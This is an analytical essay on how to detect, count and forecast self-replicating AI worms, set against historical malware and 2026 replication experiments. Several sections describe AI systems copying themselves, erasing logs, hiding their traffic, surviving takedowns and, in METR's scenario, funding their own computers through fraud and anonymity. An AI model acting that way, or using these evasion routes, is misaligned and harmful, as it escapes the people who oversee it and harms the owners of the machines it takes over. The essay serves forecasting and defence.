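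Conversely, counting machines can understate the number of copies when the machines are powerful. The Toronto worm's model fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight such GPUs could run eight copies. Seven of these servers could run 56 copies, but a forecasting question that required 50 machines would still resolve "no".

The number of programs can also differ from the number of models within one outbreak. At the success rate Guan and colleagues measured in their separate GPU test, one attempt on each of the five GPU machines in the Toronto network would have set up three or four models on average. Those models would have had to serve about 20 copies of the agent program.

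When GLM-5.2 spread across eight simulated devices, it installed a much smaller model on each. A count of infected devices or new models would have been eight, but GLM-5.2, which did the work, had not copied itself. The smaller models probably could not have taken over, since no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware reports that those other models also could not make useful requests for help from a larger model, although the researchers had given them a way to ask. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would presumably have stopped the spread.

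Counting generations of copies would expose this problem. If a copy makes another copy after investigators have cut off the machine that started the outbreak, the system is spreading by itself. Mirai would have failed this test because its operator's loader did the copying. The Toronto worm has not passed it either, because the researchers' shared GPUs stayed on throughout the main runs. Outsiders may struggle to reconstruct generations in a real outbreak. They could for Stuxnet only because the worm kept a log of the machines it had infected.

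The number of infected machines is still the most practical measure of spread. It overstates spread if the machines hold only fragments or smaller models, and understates it if many copies run on a few large servers.

### Would an AI worm leave anything to count?

Researchers recognised Mirai by a peculiarity in its scanning and Conficker by the domains it contacted. A program that works out a new attack for each machine might have no fixed signature. It might also choose its targets from local information, as the Morris worm did, and so send nothing to a network telescope.

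The Toronto worm left traces. Guan and colleagues list regular messages on unusual ports, new login keys on the machines it entered, and repeated use of the same passwords on different machines. But this worm had no means of hiding, and they warn that an attacker could direct the same model to erase logs or imitate normal traffic. Investigators might therefore find fewer traces of a criminal's worm.

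Others reply that the model's network traffic would expose the worm. Security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Tom's Hardware adds that machines sharing one model would have to exchange a lot of data, which would make them easy to detect.

This reply works better for large models than for small ones. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, GLM-5.2's file of more than a terabyte would take at least 22 hours to transfer. A file of 80 gigabytes, the most that the Toronto worm's GPU could hold, would take under two hours. A model with 9 billion parameters compressed to four bits each would be about 4.5 gigabytes and take six minutes. Few people would notice a download of that size, which is no larger than many films.

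Heavy computation is easiest to recognise as a sign of infection on the machines that would be least useful to a replicator. A TV box has no ordinary reason to run a language model for days, so finding one there would be strong evidence of infection. On a GPU server, the same activity might look like normal work. Finding a popular open-weight model on a machine would not prove infection either, since legitimate users have the same file. Counting every machine with such a model as infected would repeat the mistake behind the estimate of 86,400 devices in the Eleven11bot botnet, in which researchers mistook a normal feature of some devices for a sign of infection.

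Someone also has to monitor the machines. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a security specialist, O'Reilly, who thought monitoring would change the outcome of Palisade's replication tests. That is plausible for a company with a security team, but few households monitor their TV boxes.

A worm could reduce both the traffic and the computation by using ordinary code for routine steps and a model only when it got stuck. Tom's Hardware considers this combination possible. The ordinary code would then give investigators something fixed to look for. An adaptive worm would probably defeat any single detector, but investigators could still count part of the outbreak by combining several kinds of evidence. They should treat that count as a minimum and confirm at least some infections by examining the machines.

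### Owners and speed

Counting owners helps to separate an outbreak from an experiment. Anthropic's 15 TV boxes belonged to the researchers, and OpenAI had presumably started all of the 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident. Requiring an outbreak to involve several unrelated owners would exclude both. Malware investigators usually saw internet addresses and needed internet providers' help to identify the owners, so evidence of ownership may be slow to arrive.

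Counting owners can still give the wrong answer. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 outside systems, but the model did not copy itself to any of them, so counting their owners would give a false yes. A worm that took over thousands of servers at one cloud company could give a false no, because the servers all have the same owner. For text instructions, the relevant owner is the person who runs the agent. One person may run many agents, so the more than 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw could belong to far fewer people.

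Doubling time is less informative for an AI worm than it was for Slammer. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its network, or roughly 3.3 machines a day. If that rate were steady, the total would go from 4 to 8 in 1.2 days but from 8 to 16 in 2.4. Because the doubling time keeps changing, quoting a single figure would suggest exponential growth that the researchers did not observe.

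Text instructions might spread faster because nobody has to install a model. If each attempt succeeds 63 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 10 percent of chains will complete five steps. But an infected agent that meets two vulnerable agents will infect 1.26 of them on average, which is enough for the outbreak to grow. That calculation ignores that the text gets garbled as it spreads, which would lower the success rate at later steps.

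An operator who starts many copies at once can make software appear to be spreading by itself, as Mirai's loader may have done when 834 devices began scanning within a minute. It is also a mistake to dismiss slow growth. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that an AI worm could keep growing more slowly than some conventional malware. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. At a constant doubling time of four days, one infected device would become 50 in about 23 days and a million in about 80.

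### Takedowns and the servers behind the copies

Most worms could spread without a server to send them commands. An agent program that calls a hosted model needs that model even to choose its next target. Cutting off access to the model would therefore do more than blocking Conficker's domains did, because it would stop new infections as well as new commands.

The best test of whether defenders could stop an AI system centrally is whether it can operate without outside servers. Investigators would have to check for more than a command server, because a worm without one may still depend on a single public site from which new copies download their weights. They could also wrongly conclude that a worm depends on particular servers. Captured GPU machines that run the model for weaker devices may look like command servers, but the worm might be able to replace any that defenders remove. Guan and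 colleagues designed their worm to do this, although they did not test it in their main runs.

An attacker can keep control of malware that spreads without a server. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' attack, the text could spread between agents without the attacker's help. It also contained a command to fetch new instructions from an address the attacker controlled, which let the attacker continue to direct the infected agents.

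It is easy to misjudge whether malware has survived a takedown. If somebody had switched off the Toronto team's shared GPUs, about 20 agent programs might have stayed on the infected machines, but none could have planned another attack. Counting them as survivors would be like calling PlugX active because its copies kept contacting an address that nobody answered. But copies that stop working when a provider cancels their key could resume with another key. A takedown question should therefore be about new infections or other new activity after a fixed date, and should allow enough time for copies to return.

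If outsiders halted an AI system, that would show that defenders had some control over it. As with WannaCry, it would not show that the author had lost control. A provider may announce that it has stopped a worm after cancelling one key, while copies with other keys keep running, and outsiders would then wrongly record a halt. A provider could also stop a worm without publishing anything, in which case outsiders would miss the halt.

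### What would make shutdown hard?

The hardest AI system to shut down might be one that pays for its computers instead of infecting other people's. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) considers AI agents that earn money, for example through email fraud against businesses, and use it to buy or rent GPUs. METR estimated that 5 percent of the market for that fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It thought agents could probably use shell companies to get past basic identity checks. They could then run copies on many groups of machines, and after consulting experts, METR concluded that competent use of known anonymity methods could hide most of these groups.

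Renting would also provide far more computing power than hijacking household devices. Anthropic equated a fleet of about two million TV boxes with 40 H100 GPUs. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 40 of them would cost about $700,000 a year. Even if the price were several times higher, a successful fraud could pay for them.

Counts of infected machines would miss a system that rents its computers, because the rental companies would own the machines and see only paying customers. The RepliBench tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divide replication into obtaining resources, extracting the model's weights, copying onto new computers and persisting there. Infection counts mostly cover the copying, whereas METR's scenario depends at least as much on obtaining resources and persisting.

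METR's argument combines estimates and expert opinion, and nobody has shown an AI system doing all of this unaided. Each payment and rental agreement would also give banks and cloud companies a chance to intervene. But the scenario shows what investigators would need to know about a hard-to-stop system, such as where its money comes from, how many companies supply its computing power, and whether it could replace any suppliers it lost. Investigators could not learn any of this from the number of infected devices.

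A system might also start on household devices and move to better hardware. According to Geo News, Anthropic suggested that small models might find ways to target processors in data centres. This step is speculative, since the Korea Times reports that the company's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

### Damage and attribution

Damage would be a poor test of whether an AI system had copied itself. Attacks that involve no self-copying could cause large losses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any reported copying, and a person with stolen keys can attack several victims. A system that did copy itself could cause little damage if it quietly used spare computing power, much as most Conficker infections sat idle for years. People would also still disagree about which losses to count. Harm matters in its own right, but a forecaster should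 treat it as a separate question.

Attributing an AI worm would take more steps than attributing malware did. An investigator who recovered a weights file could compare it with published models and perhaps identify the model within hours. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so a match would not identify who released the worm or justify blaming the model's developer.

A provider's records could link a hosted model's activity to a customer's key, but if the key was stolen, they would lead investigators to its owner, who is another victim. Text instructions are also hard to trace, because anyone in a shared channel could have sent the original message and the wording may change as it spreads.

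There might also be no person to name, because a model could escape from a test without anybody deciding to release it. The developer's records might then be the only good evidence, as they were for some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models. An open-weight model running on captured machines would leave no records with its developer. A forecasting question that required a named culprit by its closing date could resolve no even if everyone agreed that the system had spread.

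### Does copying matter if viruses already do it?

Viruses and worms have copied themselves for decades, so copying does not show that an AI system is unusually capable or dangerous. Bonifacic reports a similar objection from Michael Bailey, who co-wrote the Mirai study. Bailey thinks that Mirai already worked across many kinds of device, and that AI changes the economics of such attacks more than the kind of threat. He also considers "self-replicating" a misnomer for a model split across, say, 15 devices, because no single device contains a copy.

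The experiments partly support this objection, since Palisade's researchers told their agents to replicate and the Toronto team wrote tools that did much of the copying. Ordinary software can transfer files to a machine and start a program.

Mirai could run on many types of device because people had prepared a version for each one in advance. The small model in Zhou and Freeman's tests worked out most of the unfamiliar hardware by itself, and the Toronto worm exploited newly published flaws. Mirai and Conficker could do neither unless somebody changed their code.

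Investigators can still use copying to measure how far an AI system has spread, but not as a sign that it is dangerous. To show that the system differed from earlier worms, they would need evidence that later copies had entered machines by methods nobody had built into the first copy. They would have to recover copies from several machines and compare what each had done, as Symantec did with Stuxnet's logs. If the system had learned to delete its logs, they might have little to compare.

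## How would past outbreaks have resolved a question about AI worms?

Metaculus question 31330 is whether an AI system will "self-replicate on the open internet like a computer virus" before 2030. Most of its conditions are taken from malware. If the program did not have to be an AI, four of the five main outbreaks would have resolved the question yes. The fifth, Mirai, is doubtful because its operator's loader did the copying.

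### The conditions and the forecast

*AI Warning Signs* resolves the same way as the Metaculus question and reprints its rules. Apart from the threshold of 50 devices, the fine print contains these conditions:

- The system must not rely on continued human control. A victim may click on a link, and copies may send data back to a person. But the system does not count if, after its release or escape, it needed an intentional signal from an operator to go on replicating.
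- The release may be accidental or deliberate.
- At least one copy must have been "live" and have replicated in turn. Fifty dormant copies made from a single device do not count.
- At least 10 of the devices must have a different owner. If one company owns 41 of exactly 50 infected devices, the answer is no, but one more infected device elsewhere would make it yes.

By that example, the ten outside devices could all belong to one other company, so an outbreak confined to two companies might qualify.

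The available forecasts deserve little weight. The Metaculus page showed no forecast in January 2025. On Manifold, which mostly uses play money, the price was 82 percent at the end of that month and again on 7 April, when apparently only 18 people had traded. Both prices predate the 2026 replication tests. A copy of the Manifold page from later in 2025 has the same conditions and no added rulings, so the resolver would have to settle any ambiguity from the text.

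### Five outbreaks under the same rules

The table applies the remaining conditions to each outbreak. The last column gives the time from the earliest known spread to a date by which outsiders had enough evidence for a ruling. Some rulings might have been possible sooner.

| Outbreak | Answer | Condition that decides it | Evidence at the time | When a resolver could have ruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
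| Morris worm | Yes | 50 devices | Reports from infected sites; analysis of the code | After about 6 days |
| Stuxnet | Yes | 50 devices | Symantec's count and analysis | After 464 days, or 104 days after the first public report |
| Conficker | Yes | No signal from an operator | Analysis of the code; counts of addresses | After about 10 weeks |
| Mirai | Disputed, probably no | A copy that itself replicated | The published source code | After 60 days, with the wording still in dispute |
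| WannaCry | Yes | No signal from an operator | Tests of the worm; reports from victims | Within a few days |

Nobody counted the Morris worm's victims properly, but the threshold of 50 is so low that an exact count is hardly necessary. SRI's staff found that between a third and a half of more than 120 machines were infected, or at least 40 at one institute. Reports from a few more sites would have settled both the number and the ownership condition. The researchers who had fought the worm also knew by the time they met on 8 November 1988 that it could not receive instructions.

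Stuxnet took longest because it spread for almost a year before anyone reported it. Its creators released new versions in March and April 2010, but releasing a new version sends no signal to existing copies, and copies of the March version kept spreading by themselves. People also carried the worm between computers on USB drives. The question's fine print mentions only a victim who clicks on a link, but plugging in an infected drive seems equivalent.

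Conficker's author sent it updates, so a resolver would have had to check whether the worm needed them to spread. It did not, because variants A and B could break into other computers without instructions. The best evidence is that the worm was still spreading in May 2009, after its last known update. A question about variant C alone would have been harder to resolve, since many machines received that version as an upgrade to a copy they already had.

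Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a domain before it spread and went ahead only if nothing answered, so it did not need a signal to spread. Hutchins registered the domain that afternoon, but this would not have changed how the question resolved, because the question sets no minimum duration for the outbreak.

The ownership condition would not have decided any of the five cases. The question also does not require anyone to know who released the program or why, so attribution would not have delayed a ruling. For Conficker, the question could have resolved yes in early 2009, although the worm's authorship is still unsettled.

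These rulings are much easier without the AI requirement. Every copy of a given version of a conventional worm carries the same code, so one captured sample shows what all of them can do without orders. A file of model weights does not show what a particular copy did, or whether somebody was instructing it. The person who wrote the Manifold question about a chain of three computers thought it "pretty much impossible" to distinguish a botnet run by an AI from one a person had automated with AI. If so, the condition about operator signals, which was easy to check for the Morris worm, could be the hardest to check for an AI worm.

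### Did Mirai copy itself?

A Mirai bot found vulnerable devices and guessed their passwords, and the operator's loader then installed the program.

The condition about operator signals probably does not exclude Mirai. The rules let copies send data to a person, as Mirai's bots did when they reported addresses and logins. The loader was a program that would presumably have kept installing Mirai if the operator had left it running unattended, and keeping a server online is not an intentional signal in the usual sense. A strict resolver could still cite the broader phrase "continued human control", since the operator could have stopped the growth at any time by switching the loader off.

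The requirement that a copy replicate in turn is harder for Mirai to meet. Mirai's bots were active, unlike the dormant copies in the rule's example, but they passed on addresses and passwords rather than copies of themselves. Mirai therefore probably fails this requirement under the ordinary meaning of "self-replicated".

A careful resolver could still have answered yes, because the question relies on credible sources and Bursztein, one of the botnet's investigators, calls Mirai a worm. The answer might also have changed from yes in mid-September 2016 to no in mid-October, although the botnet worked the same way throughout. Until someone published the source code on 30 September, most outsiders could see only that infected devices were scanning for more devices, which looks like the behavior of a worm.

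An AI system could cause the same dispute. Suppose an agent program copies itself to 50 machines, and every copy sends its requests to one hosted model. The fine print mentions copied weights only in an example, so it does not settle whether each device must hold a model. The agent programs would at least install one another, so they would have a stronger case for counting than Mirai's bots, which did not.

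### What happens at 5,000 or 500,000 devices?

A threshold of 50 avoids nearly all the disputes about infection counts. Higher thresholds bring them back.

| Outbreak | 50 devices | 5,000 devices | 500,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Yes | Disputed, probably no | No |
| Stuxnet | Yes | Yes | No, on the published count |
| Conficker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mirai, if the loader's copying counts | Yes | Yes | Yes for all versions together; unclear for the original botnet |
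| WannaCry | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

With a threshold of 5,000, only the answer for the Morris worm changes. It would have depended on whether the resolver trusted the press figure of 6,000 or the Harvard researcher's estimate of 1,000 to 3,000, and no later count could have shown which was right.

If the threshold were 500,000 infected machines, only Conficker would clearly resolve the question as yes. Somewhat under 4 million IP addresses were active in the Conficker outbreak in early February 2009. Even if each machine had used seven addresses, about the ratio that investigators found for Torpig over ten days, more than 500,000 machines would have been infected. Stuxnet would have needed about five times as many victims as Symantec counted to reach the threshold.

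How the question would have resolved for WannaCry depends on the source. Halstead and Righetti list about 230,000 infected systems. Kryptos Logic counted 727,000 addresses, but that figure is weaker evidence of working infections because it includes copies that the kill switch stopped.

The question also doesn't specify whether the devices must be infected at the same time. "Replicates itself onto 50 or more devices" suggests a running total, in which devices would still count after their owners removed the program. Nobody published a running total for the original Mirai botnet. It probably never had more than 300,000 devices at once, but it may have infected over 500,000 in all, because restarting a device cleared the program and other devices replaced those it lost.

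A high threshold can also delay the ruling. Infections by all versions of Mirai peaked at about 600,000 in late November 2016, but the study with that figure appeared in 2017, so someone resolving a question at the end of 2016 would not have had it.

The low threshold has a drawback for AI systems, since 50 weak devices may hold only a few working copies. But the threshold and the ownership condition together exclude the laboratory tests of 2026. The Toronto worm's copies made further copies for several generations, but its network had only 33 machines, and the researchers ran all of them.

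### A chain of three computers

To resolve yes, the Manifold question *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of only three computers, each breaking into the next against its owner's will. The AI had to write code and run commands to spread. In mid-December 2024, traders put the chance at 12 percent, and the question resolved no on 6 January 2025.

The question's creator clarified two points that the Metaculus fine print leaves open. A demonstration at a hacking conference would not have counted, because the computers' owners would have consented. Simple programs that ask an external AI for directions would not have counted either, because the AI itself had to run on several independent machines. That would exclude an agent program that relied on a hosted model, however far the program spread.

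Without the AI requirement, the Morris worm, Stuxnet, Conficker and WannaCry would all qualify again. Mirai has a better case than under the Metaculus wording, because the software only had to be "deployed by actions of" the software on the previous computer. A bot's successful password guess led to the next installation, even though the loader did the installing.

Outsiders can easily count three infected computers, but they rarely know which computer infected which. Only Stuxnet's log recorded the chain of infection. For the other worms, outsiders would have had to infer it from the code. Under the question's terms, "overwhelming evidence" of a chain was enough, even if nobody had observed it directly.

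Manifold's question *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware* has a looser definition of an AI worm. It would count a virus that spread across users' hardware if a malicious person had designed it with a neural network as one component. A conventional worm that used a small neural network to guess passwords might qualify, although most people would not call it an AI system that copies itself.

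### A "major" attack

On Metaculus, 32 forecasters gave a combined probability of 35 percent that a major cyberattack, virus, worm or similar event using large language models in "some important way" would occur by 30 September 2024. The page showed a range of 25 to 63 percent around that figure. Some of the spread may reflect different ideas of what "major" and "important" meant. The question resolved no.

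Requiring an outbreak to be "major" would almost reverse the results for Conficker and Mirai. Conficker passes every threshold in the table, but a resolver could reasonably have called it minor because its author never used it for a large attack. Mirai probably fails the requirement that the software copy itself, but most people would call its attack on Dyn major. WannaCry would have passed easily because it disrupted hospitals. Stuxnet would have passed if physical sabotage counted, but perhaps not if the resolver required a large financial loss.

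A major attack can happen without any copying. AI agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so it might have satisfied this wording if it had happened before the deadline. It would still not resolve the Metaculus question about self-replication.

### What the GovAI survey measured

Halstead and Righetti's study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) contains the most detailed estimates of the risk from AI-enabled worms, but it covers yet another kind of event. They define a worm as malware that can spread from system to system without the attacker breaking into each one separately. Their estimates cover only "data-damaging worms", which wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many systems. Of the five outbreaks here, only WannaCry fits that definition.

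The study also excludes worms that can change their own code after release. It therefore covers people who use AI to write conventional worms, but not adaptive programs like the Toronto worm. A conventional worm written with AI could cause $10 billion of damage without satisfying the Metaculus question, because no AI system would have copied itself. Conversely, an AI system could satisfy the question by spreading quietly to 50 devices without damaging any data.

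Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to AI worms is a shortage of "elite exploits". These are attack programs that need no action by the victim, run any code the attacker chooses with at least administrator privileges, and work on over 10 million systems. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits of this kind, developed by the US National Security Agency, within two months of their leak.

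Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the probability that its members could launch such a worm by the probability that at least one would be willing to. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the probability of at least one attack in a year is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If two classes had probabilities of 10 and 20 percent and the others had zero, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. Multiplying that by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage, so an attack that did $10 billion in damage would give $2.8 billion a year. The researchers supplied the damage figures themselves, with a range of $1 billion to $150 billion.

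The formula treats the classes as independent, although one leak can equip several of them at once, as happened in 2017. That would make the model's probability of at least one attack too high. Shared leaks also make the historical rate that Halstead and Righetti use for comparison, about 13 percent a year, less reliable. The rate comes from two attacks since 2009, and both followed the same leak, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

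The survey compared a world without further AI progress with one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. In the second scenario, anyone could download the AI model, and it had no safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With the new capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, experts | About 12 percent | 41 percent |
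| The same, superforecasters | About 5 percent | 15 percent |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Superforecasters are people who scored highly in past forecasting tournaments. Both groups thought the capability would roughly triple the chance of a very damaging worm. That agreement is more informative than the dollar figures, which Halstead and Righetti themselves find implausibly high even for a world without AI progress. The historical record suggests only about $1 billion a year.

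Very small probabilities can explain part of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. At that probability, a $5 trillion loss would add nearly $5 billion to the expected yearly damage, several times the historical figure. Few people can reliably tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, but the choice changes this part of the estimate tenfold.

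Halstead and Righetti invited only 33 people. They chose the experts partly for their availability, and some of them had already commented on drafts. The first round, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and 8 experts, of whom 6 completed the full survey. Only 4 experts took part in the second round, in December 2025 and January 2026. With so few experts, one changed answer could noticeably move the median. Respondents also had no chance to discuss their answers and revise them.

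Nobody can score these forecasts against what happens in 2026. The first scenario assumed that AI would not improve, and it did. The second hasn't clearly happened, because Anthropic has not publicly released its Mythos model without strong safeguards against hacking. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version would meet their condition. The median expert expected that capability in 2031 according to their summary, or 2032 according to the main text. The median superforecaster expected it two years earlier in each case. The researchers now consider those dates conservative.
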